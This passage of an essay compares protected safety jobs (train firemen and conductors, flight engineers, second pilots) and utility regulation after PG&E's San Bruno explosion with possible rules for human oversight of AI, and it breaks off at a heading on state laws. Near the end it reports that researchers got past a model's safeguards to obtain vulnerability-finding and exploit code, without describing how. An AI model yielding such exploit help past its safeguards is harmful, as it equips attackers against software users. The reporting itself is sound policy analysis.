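In 1962 a presidential commission concluded that diesel locomotives hauling freight or working in yards didn't need firemen, because other crew members could keep a lookout. The union threatened a national strike. Congress imposed arbitration in August 1963, and the arbitrators let railroads abolish up to 90% of these jobs while protecting long-serving firemen. The dispute resumed when the ruling expired in 1966 and continued until a 1972 agreement phased the job out.

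Some states also required firemen by law. In 1968 the Supreme Court upheld such a law in Arkansas, finding that the evidence on safety was conflicting and that legislators should decide.

A union contract, the threat of a strike and a few state laws kept firemen on the trains. Profit can't explain why they lasted so long, since many railroads were in financial trouble by the 1960s.

### The two-person train crew

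Other jobs on the train disappeared too, and the average crew shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). The remaining two are the engineer and the conductor. The conductor is in charge of the train, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns. In recent years, more railroads have started running trains with one-person crews.

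Regulators took an interest in crew size after July 2013, when a crude-oil train with a one-person crew derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and the explosions killed 47 people. Canadian investigators couldn't establish that a second crew member would have prevented the accident. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) proposed a two-person minimum in 2016, but dropped it in 2019 because its accident data didn't show that one-person crews were less safe. A court threw out that decision in 2021, partly because the FRA had failed to address safety concerns. The agency proposed a minimum again in 2022 and issued the rule in April 2024.

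The rule requires two-person train crews by default. Smaller railroads can keep one-person operations that began at least two years before the rule, or start new ones that don't carry hazardous materials, if they notify the FRA and adopt certain safety procedures. Large railroads, and any railroad that wants to start carrying hazardous materials with one person, must first convince the FRA that using one person would be "as safe or safer" than using two.

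The FRA had no statistics showing that a second person prevents accidents. It pointed instead to freight trains nearly three miles long, and to a rise of more than 40% in the rate of accidents caused by human error between 2013 and 2022. It also cited failures in the automatic system meant to prevent collisions, and listed eight safety tasks that the system can't take over from a conductor. One former engineer testified that when the horn and bell failed to warn a young child on the track, a conductor ran out onto the front of the locomotive to warn the child.

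Six railroads and two trade associations challenged the rule, and on August 11, 2026 the court upheld it 2-1. The majority held that a regulator needn't wait for enough crashes to prove its case. The dissenting judge objected that the FRA hadn't linked accidents caused by human error to crew size. The taxpayers' group NTU, whose foundation supported the railroads in court, argues in *Eleventh Circuit Upholds "Full Crew" Railroad Regulation, 2-1* that one-person crews have been operating safely.

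Unions did much to secure the rule. The radio station WDEZ reported that they fought to maintain crew levels while railroads faced intense scrutiny over a 2023 derailment in East Palestine, Ohio. That accident is weak evidence for the rule, since the train had three people aboard. The Biden administration issued the rule, and the Trump administration continued to support it, defending it in court. The engineers' union, BLET, gave the Trump administration full credit for that defence.

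Market power did not protect the conductor's job. Union Pacific and BNSF, two of the few major railroads left after decades of mergers, joined the case against the rule. They could afford a second crew member but wanted more freedom to run trains without one.

The railroads argued that the wages they could otherwise save were the rule's largest cost. The FRA estimated the total cost at only $6.6 million over ten years, and the court noted that railroads can still save those wages if they show that a one-person crew is safe. But according to a study submitted by the railroads' association, automation could give trucks a labour-cost advantage. The rule limits railroads' ability to undercut each other by removing conductors, but it doesn't cover trucks, so some freight could move to the roads if trucks become driverless while trains keep two people.

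### The flight engineer

The first flight engineers were mechanics who repaired aircraft at remote airfields. In 1948, after a series of fatal crashes, the Civil Aeronautics Board required a flight engineer on every four-engine airliner weighing more than 80,000 pounds. In the FAA's *World* (1981), agency historian Nick Komons called the rule odd. An aircraft's weight doesn't determine how hard its pilots work, and none of the crashes had happened for lack of a flight engineer. The rule also didn't cover the DC-4, which was involved in most of the crashes.

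The Douglas DC-6 had a cockpit built for two, so its flight engineer sat in a spare seat, out of reach of the controls. American Airlines complained that the engineer would have nothing to do. The board replied that a third crew member provided an extra pair of eyes.

As jets arrived in the late 1950s, the pilots' union, ALPA, demanded that a pilot fill every cockpit seat. American Airlines had already promised the third seat to its flight engineers, who had their own union. American paid for an extra pilot with no meaningful duties to avoid a strike that would ground its expensive new jets, and other airlines followed. Removing this fourth crew member, known in the industry as the "featherbird", took nearly six years of labour disputes and a presidential commission.

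Protection from competition probably helped keep this job. Regulators limited entry and controlled fares, so a cheaper newcomer couldn't easily undercut an airline that paid four people to sit in the cockpit. Protection may also have strengthened the unions by making strikes more costly, as at the iron ore mines. But the airlines spent the money they gained from it on the workers who could ground their planes, whether or not those workers made flying safer.

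In 1965 the FAA replaced the weight limit with a test of crew workload, and two years later it certified the Boeing 737 for a crew of two. Several American airlines still flew it with three. ALPA's *Aviation's Safeguard* attributes the larger crew partly to the union's own policy.

Bargaining then settled crew size one airline at a time, according to the *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981). Arbitrators gave United's 737s a third crew member in 1970. A year later, another arbitrator let Aloha Airlines fly the same aircraft with two, because the airline operated in fair weather and light traffic. Frontier's pilots gave up the third crew member in 1976, before Congress deregulated the industry, and Wien's pilots did so in 1979 after a long strike. Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner* reports that United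 kept three-person crews until 1981.

### The 1981 task force

In 1980 the FAA approved a new jet, the DC-9-80, for a crew of two. The pilots' union, ALPA, objected and planned a walkout for March 1981. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reports that an agreement with the union averted the walkout and led to a task force. President Reagan appointed McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf to it to decide whether two people could safely fly the DC-9-80 and other new jets.

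Investigators named the crew as a cause or factor in 74 of 230 accidents involving scheduled American passenger jets between 1971 and 1980.

| Accident rate, 1971–1980 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
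| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the difference in the first row was too large to attribute to chance, and most of it came from the Boeing 747, where turbulence injuries dominated the figures. For crew-related accidents, two-person crews did slightly better per departure but worse per hour. The accident files couldn't show whether crew size mattered, because investigators hadn't considered it as a cause in any of the cases.

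Some evidence did favour having a third crew member. Two-person crews seemed to report straying from their assigned altitude more often, though the reports were voluntary and unverified. When three-person crews noticed another aircraft in time to avoid it, the third member saw it first in 37% of cases. That is roughly the share we would expect if all three looked equally hard, and the pilots might have seen the aircraft a moment later anyway.

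On July 2, 1981, McLucas and colleagues concluded that safety didn't justify a third crew member on the DC-9-80, the Boeing 757 and 767 or the Airbus A310. They preferred other improvements, such as collision-avoidance systems and fewer cockpit distractions. ALPA's leaders accepted the conclusion, and two-pilot cockpits became standard on new airliners.

The task force could compare jets with two-person and three-person crews over more than 14 years in which both had flown. Two-person crews had made over 19 million departures without a measurably worse safety record. Few firms that drop human oversight of AI will have such good evidence to rely on.

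### Flying the cruise with one pilot

The second pilot's job also exists partly because of law. Airlines protested in 1930 that they couldn't afford copilots, and American officials withdrew a proposal to require them. The FAA's historian recounts that officials did require copilots on larger aircraft a year later.

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, for two to two and a half hours at a time. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) required this to be at least as safe as flying with two pilots. In January 2025 it postponed its decision from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, 2025). In June 2025 it published research concluding that, with current cockpits, equal safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" (AIN, *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research*, 2025).

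Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) report in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* that two pilots check each other's decisions, and that current technology can do this for only some tasks. In one simulator test, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the resting pilot returned.

A second pilot also notices when the first falls ill. One simulation study suggested that noticing takes 90 seconds on average, and existing sensors can't detect illness as reliably. A pilot who has just woken up may think less clearly for up to 35 minutes, so waking the second pilot in an emergency doesn't immediately restore a full crew. A pilot flying alone also can't leave to use the toilet.

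These findings don't prove that flying with one pilot during cruise is dangerous. The simulator tests were small, and one found no sign that a recently woken pilot made the crew worse at handling an engine fire. Manufacturers also hadn't given Rutten and colleagues details of some systems meant to support the crew, so the researchers couldn't judge how well these would work.

Removing the second pilot was expected to bring little financial benefit unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours, so we don't yet know whether airlines would keep the job if cutting it saved a lot of money.

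Pilots' unions opposed the plan. Their international federation, IFALPA, argues that automation can help two pilots but can't replace one of them. ALPA's *RCO Update* (2025) notes that EASA has since shifted parts of its rulemaking to "Smart Cockpits", but warns that the pressure for smaller crews continues. For now, the law still requires a second pilot in the cockpit. The evidence that the second pilot improves safety is more specific than anything the Civil Aeronautics Board offered in 1948.

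### Who has to prove that the person is needed?

Accident statistics settled none of these disputes, so the outcomes depended heavily on which side had to prove its case. The 1981 task force found no measurable benefit from a third crew member and let airlines drop the job. The FRA used similar reasoning about trains in 2019, but its 2024 rule makes large railroads show that one person would be as safe as two. EASA likewise expects evidence of equal safety before it allows one pilot to fly alone. A firm would find it much harder to dismiss the people overseeing its AI if it first had to prove that the system was as safe without them.

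Asking the workers doesn't settle the question either. More than 98.5% of the roughly 13,500 comments on the FRA's proposal supported it, but McLucas and colleagues found that pilots tended to trust whichever crew size they were used to. Workers' testimony is more useful when they describe something they do that the machine can't, as with the conductor who warned the child.

### Protected jobs and effective oversight

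A law or contract can protect a job without giving the person the information, time and authority that oversight requires. The flight engineer in the DC-6's spare seat could warn the pilots but couldn't reach the controls, and the fourth crew member on the early jets had no meaningful duties. A second pilot, by contrast, can question a decision and take over the aircraft. A rule about how many people are in the crew is easier to enforce than one that requires them to pay attention. But if a law only required AI companies to employ a certain number of reviewers, they could comply by hiring people who see very little and can't stop anything.

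The comparison with AI has limits. Trains and airliners changed slowly enough for these disputes to last decades. The agreement that put firemen on diesels came 35 years before the one that phased them out. AI systems improve much faster, so a regulator that spends several years studying one may finish after the company has replaced it.

Train crews and pilots also physically controlled the machine. They could take over when its automatic systems failed, and they would probably be among the first to die if they made a serious mistake. When they went on strike, the trains and planes stopped, which gave their unions much of their power. If the people who review an AI system's decisions went on strike, their employer could keep the system running without them.

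## Can a regulated utility monopoly be made to pay for oversight?

If a rule requires two people on every train, the railroad has to find the money for their wages. A utility regulator requires safety staff and also sets the monopoly's prices high enough to cover their wages. In principle, the company can then afford human oversight and gains nothing by dropping it.

### The utility bargain

The regulator of an electricity or gas network usually starts by working out how much the company may collect from its customers in a year:

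allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (permitted return × invested capital)

Operating costs include wages, fuel and repairs. Depreciation spreads the cost of a long-lived asset, such as a pipeline, over the years the company uses it. Invested capital is the money investors have put into such assets and not yet recovered through depreciation. The price is allowed revenue divided by expected sales.

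Suppose a single company supplies all AI-drafted reports. It has operating costs of $100 million a year, depreciation of $30 million and taxes of $10 million. Investors have $500 million in the business, and the regulator permits a return of 8%, or $40 million. Allowed revenue is therefore $180 million, and if the company sells 10 million reports, each costs $18. If the regulator then requires human review that costs $20 million a year, allowed revenue rises to $200 million and the price to $20, but investors still get $40 million.

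Customers pay for all of this, including any review that protects someone else. If a regulator made a lender review refused applications and added the cost to the price of loans, borrowers would be paying for a review that protects the people who were refused.

If the company later dismisses its reviewers, the regulator takes the $20 million back out of the price. The unregulated monopolist described earlier gained $225 a day by dropping its checkers, but the regulated company would gain nothing, so even a small fine should be enough to deter it.

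### Why approved money may not buy oversight

In practice, prices don't follow costs that closely. Large Californian utilities ask for new funding every three years, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Safety-Related Spending Accountability Report for Pacific Gas and Electric* (2016). Once the commission (CPUC) has decided, a utility may move the money to other purposes if it has good reason. If our company dismissed its reviewers just after a decision, it could keep $20 million a year until the next one, raising its pre-tax profit by half.

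Regulators accept some delay because it rewards companies for finding real savings. But a company's accounts can look the same whether it has found a cheaper way to do its safety work or stopped doing it.

The formula also treats people and equipment differently. A utility recovers its reviewers' wages but earns nothing on them, while it earns a return on capital for as long as the investment lasts. In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that if the permitted return is higher than investors require, each extra dollar of capital is profitable, so the firm uses more capital than the cheapest method would need.

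Suppose investors would accept a 6% return, and the company could replace its reviewers with a $200 million monitoring system that lasts ten years. The permitted 8% would give investors $4 million more than they require in the first year and $22 million more over the system's life. Customers would pay $36 million for the system in the first year ($20 million of depreciation and a $16 million return), falling to $21.6 million in the tenth, compared with $20 million a year for the reviewers. The company would still prefer the system even if it caught no more errors than the reviewers.

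The same bias affects what a company cuts. The California Public Utilities Commission explains that underspending on staff or capital can raise profits in the short term, but underspending on capital lowers them in the long term because the company gives up the return it would have earned on that investment. A regulator could correct this by letting the company earn a margin on reviewers' wages, but the company would then profit from hiring more reviewers than it needs.

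The hardest problem is that the company knows which work is urgent and whether anyone has done it, while the regulator mostly relies on what the company reports. A pipeline explosion in California showed how much this matters.

### Pacific Gas and Electric

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) supplies gas and electricity to about 16 million customers in northern and central California. On September 9, 2010, one of its gas transmission pipelines burst in a residential area of San Bruno, near San Francisco. The explosion and fire killed eight people, injured 58 and destroyed 38 homes.

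Wetzell (2014), the CPUC's judge in the case, found in *Presiding Officer's Decision* that PG&E had committed 32 violations. Some dated from the construction of that part of the pipeline in 1956, and many had continued for years.

PG&E employed people to watch its pipelines, but took 95 minutes to stop the gas. The CPUC's safety division argued that nobody was clearly in charge. Even after a colleague had correctly identified the ruptured pipeline, some control-room operators still thought a smaller local pipe had broken. A mechanic saw the fire from his house, set off to get his tools before anyone called him, and worked out which valves to close partly from television news. PG&E called its response "reasonable, adequate, effective and prompt", but Wetzell found that its emergency planning had violated federal rules.

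The CPUC also wanted to know whether customers had already paid for safety work that PG&E hadn't done. Its safety division hired Overland Consulting to audit PG&E's gas transmission and storage business. PG&E's witness disagreed with the results, and Harpster (2012) replied for the auditors with revised figures in *Rebuttal Testimony of Gary Harpster*.

| | Auditor | PG&E's witness |
|---|---|---|
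| Operations and maintenance compared with approved amounts, 1997–2010 | $40 million under | $19 million over |
| Capital spending compared with approved amounts, 1997–2010 | $117 million under | $262 million over |
| Average return on shareholders' investment, 1999–2010 | 14.3% | 14.6% |
| Revenue beyond what the authorised return required, 1999–2010 | $435 million | $480 million |

Both sides agreed that the business had been very profitable. Its authorised return in those years was between 10.6% and 11.4%. Underspending explains only part of the surplus. By Harpster's count, $244 million came from collecting more revenue than the rates had assumed, which leaves about $190 million from costs that were lower than the rates allowed.

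The two sides disagreed about spending partly because they counted different expenses. PG&E's witness included $22 million that the company had spent responding to the explosion. Harpster thought it absurd to treat that money as ordinary maintenance when PG&E's own violations had caused the explosion.

Wetzell declined to choose between the two witnesses. In every year except 2004, the CPUC had approved a settlement on PG&E's rates instead of deciding how much PG&E should spend on each kind of work. Both witnesses had tried to work backwards from the settlements, and Wetzell held that neither method could show whether PG&E had overspent or underspent. For 2004, when the CPUC had set the amounts itself, both witnesses largely agreed that PG&E had spent about $70 million less than those amounts. But PG&E's accounts didn't separate safety work from other work, so neither did that figure. More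 than two years into a formal investigation, the regulator still couldn't determine whether the company had spent the safety money.

There was much better evidence that PG&E had cut its safety work, whatever the rates had allowed for. Wetzell drew on testimony from Harpster that PG&E hadn't rebutted:

- The number of unionised maintenance workers on the transmission and storage system fell from a peak of 302 to 220 between 1998 and 2010.
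- PG&E dropped a programme that would have replaced 165 miles of transmission pipeline between 2000 and 2010, and replaced 25 miles under its successor.
- Inspections from inside the pipe, using a device that travels through it, fell from an average of 125 miles a year in 2005–08 to 26 miles a year in 2009–10. PG&E turned to a cheaper method that looks for external corrosion, although its engineers said they would "strongly prefer" the internal inspections on higher-stress pipelines.
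- In 2008 the budget for maintenance projects was 47% below what the staff had requested. An internal review had warned that the system's long-term reliability was in jeopardy.

The fault had been in the ground since 1956, but these cuts may have made PG&E less likely to find it. They also show why a regulator needs more than a list of approved amounts. PG&E's engineers knew what the cheaper inspections would miss, and their managers overruled them because of the cost.

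The Los Angeles Times' *Funds for safety went to utility execs' pay instead, PUC president says* reported in 2015 that PG&E had received approval in 2007 to spend $5 million replacing a high-risk section of pipeline north of the blast site. PG&E never did the work, and in 2010 it asked for another $5 million for the same job. Michael Picker, the CPUC's new president, told state senators that PG&E had in some cases diverted safety money to executive pay. PG&E replied that, even before the explosion, it had spent more on gas safety than its regulators had provided for.

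A second audit looked at the smaller pipes that carry gas to homes. Overland concluded that PG&E had left more than $50 million unspent on these pipes between 1999 and 2010, and that its gas distribution business had earned more than its authorised return, as AP's *Audit* reported in 2013. The auditors couldn't say exactly where the money had gone, and they blamed ineffective executives. PG&E disputed some of the findings, but it had already admitted when the CPUC opened its investigation that its past gas operations "were not what they should have been" (PG&E, 2012).

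In 2015 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) ordered the shareholders of Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) to pay $1.6 billion. According to the Public Utilities Fortnightly's *CPUC Penalizes PG&E $1.6 Billion for Pipeline Violations*, this included $850 million for safety improvements, a $400 million credit to gas customers, a $300 million fine, and about $50 million for other remedies. PG&E would earn no return on most of the safety investment. *Decision Different of President Picker* (Picker, 2015) proposed the $300 million fine as a reduction from the $950 million in an alternative proposal.

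The penalty was nearly four times the surplus the auditors had calculated, so PG&E's shareholders would have done better if the company had kept its pipelines safe. But the CPUC imposed it almost five years after the explosion, and might never have investigated the spending if the pipe had held. By then, a scandal over improper communications between PG&E and senior CPUC decision-makers had also called the relationship between the two organisations into question. The Senate hearings at which Picker spoke followed that scandal.

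### Returning unspent money

California now removes some of the profit from underspending. Under Section 969 of the California Public Utilities Code, a gas company must keep a separate account for its programme to find and repair dangerous transmission pipelines. Any money left at the end of a funding cycle goes back to customers with interest. If the same rule covered human review, our company would owe its customers $60 million plus interest after three years without reviewers. Until then, it could still use their money at a low rate of interest.

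Such an account doesn't make the company do the work. It can even discourage extra work if the company has to return what it doesn't spend but can't recover what it spends above the approved amount. The law lets the CPUC choose a two-way account, under which the company returns any underspending and can recover any overspending. But a company that recovers whatever it spends has little reason to control its costs, so the regulator has to check its spending more closely.

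The CPUC also began comparing PG&E's spending with the amounts the regulator had approved. In 2014 and 2015, PG&E spent $7.99 billion of the $8.06 billion authorised for safety-related work, a shortfall of about 1%, or 3% after allowing for costs that PG&E could recover from customers later.

Spending on some individual programmes was much further from the approved amount. The CPUC had made mapping of local gas pipes a safety priority, but PG&E spent only 43% of the approved amount on it in 2014 and 44% in 2015. It also spent 38% less than approved on replacing gas mains in 2014. PG&E said it had moved money from the mains to the pipes connecting them to customers, which may have been sensible. The regulator can see such a change by comparing approved and actual spending, and can ask about it, but an engineer still has to judge whether it made anyone safer.

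By 2024 PG&E had 103 accounts for tracking costs and revenue. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Balancing Accounts Performance Audit* (2026) examined 14 of them closely, testing $167 million of spending out of $1.3 billion. It found $3.3 million in reporting errors, about $893,000 of incorrect interest, $395,000 of contract spending without the requested documents, and a duplicate payment of $2,200. PG&E didn't dispute these findings. The auditors had found similar errors in an earlier year.

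These are small sums for a company of PG&E's size, and the regulator can follow the money much better than it could in 2010. But the audit of 2024 spending didn't appear until June 2026, and it checked whether PG&E had spent the money on permitted purposes, not whether the work was any good. An AI company could pass a similar audit by submitting invoices for reviewers who approve everything.

Inspections also take up the time of the staff being inspected. When the CPUC audited PG&E's pipeline inspection programme in May 2010, preparing for the audit took about two-thirds of the responsible team's time for six months. The CPUC's safety division took this as a sign of how much work the team had left undone.

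### Nuclear plants without guaranteed revenue

If guaranteed cost recovery protected safety, taking it away should have made nuclear plants more dangerous. The best test is the American nuclear industry, where utilities sold about half of the country's reactors in the late 1990s and early 2000s to independent companies that had to sell their electricity at market prices. Regulated utilities kept the rest.

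Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at the reactors that were sold with the change at those that weren't. If the whole industry was getting safer, both groups should have improved, so the difference between the two changes estimates the effect of the sale. Railroad deregulation didn't allow this kind of comparison.

The sold plants became safer, if anything. Hausman found fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions, lower radiation exposure for workers and fewer of the sudden power changes that indicate a malfunction. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. The plants also produced considerably more electricity after the sales, which one might expect to cause more accidents.

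Hausman suggests that the new owners had more to lose from a shutdown. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor spends $20 on each extra megawatt-hour and sells it for $40, each day offline costs its owner $480,000, and a month costs $14.4 million, before repairs. A utility that can recover its costs from customers may lose much less, so the guaranteed revenue that pays for careful work also reduces the financial penalty for carelessness.

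Lei and Tsai (2019) have since questioned this result in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*. When they corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods of research on emergency shutdowns, the effect of the sales became much smaller and less statistically significant. It was no longer significant when they left out 2008 and 2009, or used only the years before 2008. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*, published in the same journal.

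A result that depends on data from two years is weak evidence that markets make reactors safer. But the replication doesn't show that the sales made reactors more dangerous, and Hausman's other measures, such as fires and radiation exposure, don't depend on counting shutdowns. I conclude only that reactors stayed about as safe without guaranteed revenue.

Even that depends on the safety regulator. The sales removed the guarantee that customers would cover a plant's costs, but not the rules about how to run it. Hausman stresses that owners fear a shutdown because the regulator can order one, and that limited liability would otherwise leave them too little reason to prevent a catastrophe. An owner about to close a plant might also skip repairs, since it would have few future profits to protect. Nobody can directly measure the chance of a disaster that hasn't happened.

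For AI, this suggests that the power to take a system out of service may improve oversight more than a guaranteed return would. A company would have a strong reason to hire more reviewers if it lost all its revenue whenever an inspector found them overloaded.

### Is AI a natural monopoly?

The usual case for a utility begins with natural monopoly, where one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more. Suppose an AI model costs $1 billion to train and $1 a year to run for each customer. One firm could serve 500 million customers for $1.5 billion in the first year, but two firms that each trained a model would spend $2.5 billion between them. If competition pushed the price down to $1 a year, neither would recover the cost of training.

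In 2022 the law professor Tejas Narechania argued that machine learning has the features of a natural monopoly. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, extended the analysis to the whole AI supply chain, which they divided into chips, cloud computing, models and applications. They found that a few firms dominate important parts of chip production and that Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate cloud computing, but that the market for applications is booming.

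They propose borrowing several rules from utility law. Regulators could set prices, require a company to serve all customers on equal terms, or bar a company at one level of the supply chain from operating at another. They also suggest publicly provided AI. They want these rules in place before abuses occur, because they expect later antitrust cases to be less effective and AI companies to become harder to regulate as they grow.

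They want to limit the power of dominant firms and help the businesses that depend on them compete, rather than protect oversight by sheltering firms from competition. If they succeeded, a thousand lenders would get AI on fair terms and might compete even harder to do without human reviewers. Price regulation could still cover the cost of oversight at the AI developer, but the regulator would have to require that oversight separately.

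*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) accepts that training the best model is enormously expensive. But it argues that another company can match that model six months later for a fraction of the cost, because training methods keep improving and each further gain in ability takes disproportionately more computing power. Several companies release these catch-up models for free, so a leader can't charge a high price for long.

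Goldstein and Salib also reject the comparison with social media, where each new user makes a service more valuable to the rest. AI companies once seemed likely to benefit similarly, by using their customers' data to train better models. Goldstein and Salib argue that progress now depends more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks in a virtual environment and learns from the results. A newcomer can build such environments without having any customers.

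Their argument covers general-purpose models, not chips or cloud computing, so it doesn't conflict with much of what Narechania and Sitaraman say about those markets. Its strength also depends on how much a six-month lead matters to customers. A customer drafting routine letters may be happy with last spring's model, but a bank defending itself against hackers who have this autumn's model probably won't be.

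If Goldstein and Salib are right, an AI utility would need constant legal protection from competitors. Nobody lays a second gas main down the same street, because it would never be profitable, but many companies would want to sell AI in competition with the official supplier.

They also warn that regulating prices and quality would be particularly harmful, because companies invest in innovation in the hope of temporary monopoly profits. They think the best response to AI companies gaining market power might be to do nothing, at least at first. Someone who believes AI is already improving too fast for people to oversee might see slower innovation as an advantage of the utility model.

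### Would the model fit AI?

Utility regulation developed for services that change slowly. A unit of gas is much the same from one decade to the next, so a regulator can compare this year's costs with last year's. Californian utilities prepare their spending estimates at least two years in advance, so the estimates are at least four years old by the last year of a three-year cycle. An AI company's estimates from four years ago would describe different products from its current ones.

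Falling costs would also be a problem. If cheaper computing cut our company's other operating costs by 30% soon after a decision, its pre-tax profit would rise from $40 million to $70 million, and the price would stay at $20 until the next review. The regulator could adjust prices every few months, but it would then have to rely even more on the company's own figures.

Narechania and Sitaraman answer that the industry's basic structure is stable even though its products aren't, and that many of the likely harms are already clear. That is a good argument for equal-access rules, which don't need updating with every new model, but a weaker one for a formula that needs an accurate figure for the cost of review.

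Oversight is also harder to measure than pipeline work. The CPUC struggled to establish what PG&E had done with its money, even though miles of inspected pipe are easy to count. A regulator of AI could count reviewers, cases and minutes per case, but these counts don't show whether the reviewers are paying attention. It might do better to insert known errors into the cases and see how many the reviewers catch. It would also need companies to report failures in a standard form, as nuclear plants do, so that it could compare failures across companies.

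Customers must also have no alternative. Suppose half of our company's customers switch to a cheaper foreign service that nobody reviews. If the company's review costs and half of its other operating costs fall in proportion to sales, and everything else stays the same, its total costs drop only from $200 million to $165 million. It has to recover them from 5 million reports instead of 10 million, so the regulated price rises from $20 to $33, which gives the remaining customers a stronger reason to leave. Trucks and barges took business from the regulated railroads in a similar way before 1980, but they had to be physically present. A foreign AI service needs only an internet connection, and a customer can run a downloaded model without any supplier.

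The data centre is probably the closest match to a traditional utility. It is large, expensive and fixed in place, and an inspector can visit it. A regulator could cover the cost of people who monitor how customers use its computers. But the lender's reviewers work for the lender, far down the supply chain, where new firms can enter most easily and a guaranteed price would be hardest to maintain.

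## Do licences protect oversight or the firms that hold them?

A regulated monopoly struggles when customers can buy the same service from an unregulated seller. Licensing addresses this by making it illegal to sell without permission. It can also leave several firms in the market, so no regulator has to set their prices. Whether licensing helps human oversight depends on which firms it keeps out.

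### Careless firms and small firms

Suppose the two lenders from the start of this discussion need a licence, and the authority grants one only to lenders whose staff review every application. The lender without reviewers has to hire some or close. Its $40 advantage disappears, and no lender loses applicants to a faster one because they all now take a day or two. Competition pushes the price of a loan towards $210, the cost with review, instead of $200, so the licence protects oversight without giving any lender a large profit.

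But a licence also has costs of its own, such as audits, lawyers and paperwork, and many of them are the same for a small firm as for a large one. If they come to $10 million a year, the burden looks like this:

| Annual revenue | Licence cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $20 million | 50% |
| $100 million | 10% |
| $1 billion | 1% |
| $20 billion | 0.05% |

A firm that makes 15 cents of profit on each dollar of revenue, after paying its reviewers, needs about $67 million in revenue to cover the licence. A smaller firm has to leave the market, however carefully it supervises its AI, and the remaining firms can charge more.

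Those higher prices may help oversight. A profitable licence, like the bank charters Keeley studied, gives its holder something to lose. If a firm earns $30 million a year in rent because small rivals stay out, its licence is worth $300 million at an interest rate of 10%. Suppose the firm could save $40 million a year by secretly dropping its reviewers, but doing so carried a one-in-five chance each year of losing the licence. The expected loss would be $60 million a year, which is more than the saving, so the firm would keep its reviewers. If easier entry cut the rent to $10 million, the expected loss would fall to $20 million and the firm would drop them.

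An authority that makes its licence cheap for newcomers therefore loses some of its power over established firms. It also has to be willing to revoke a licence, which is hard if there are only three suppliers and hospitals and banks depend on the one that would lose it.

### The American system in late 2026

No federal law makes American developers get a licence before they release an AI model. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a voluntary arrangement. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are capable enough at cyber operations to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had set 90 days, according to the legal publication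 Lawfare. The order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took two models off the market anyway. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of cybersecurity partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The government responded on June 12 by barring foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

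In Anthropic's own tests, several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic still trained a new automated filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. The government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) described the result as an "ad hoc regulatory environment".

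OpenAI meanwhile gave its new GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and waited until July for approval to release it widely.

Conner (2026) calls this a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare analysis, after making the full argument in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but that after what happened to Anthropic, no developer could safely treat a government request as optional. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion while Fable 5 was still unavailable. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it the worst version of licensing because officials acted after the model was released and without agreed thresholds for what makes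 a model too dangerous.

The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but didn't publish it. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that in September the group Protect Democracy was suing for information about the framework. Conner notes that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether a developer can still share its models with other governments.

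As far as outsiders can tell, this system does little for human oversight. The tests in the order measure what a model can do to computer systems, and Anthropic's main fix was a better filter. A firm could satisfy the government on both the tests and the filter without employing anyone to watch its AI agents.

The system also concentrates power, however. Conner points out that a president could hold back one company's model while clearing a competitor's in which the president's family had invested, and could do so in secret. Rivals might also learn to use the system against each other. Amazon sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service, so it had little reason to want Fable 5 withdrawn, but it also develops its own models. If one company's report can take another's product off the market for 18 days, a less friendly competitor has a good reason to look for flaws.

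Conner accepts that a president may need to stop a dangerous model and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Conner wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

### State laws that exempt small developers

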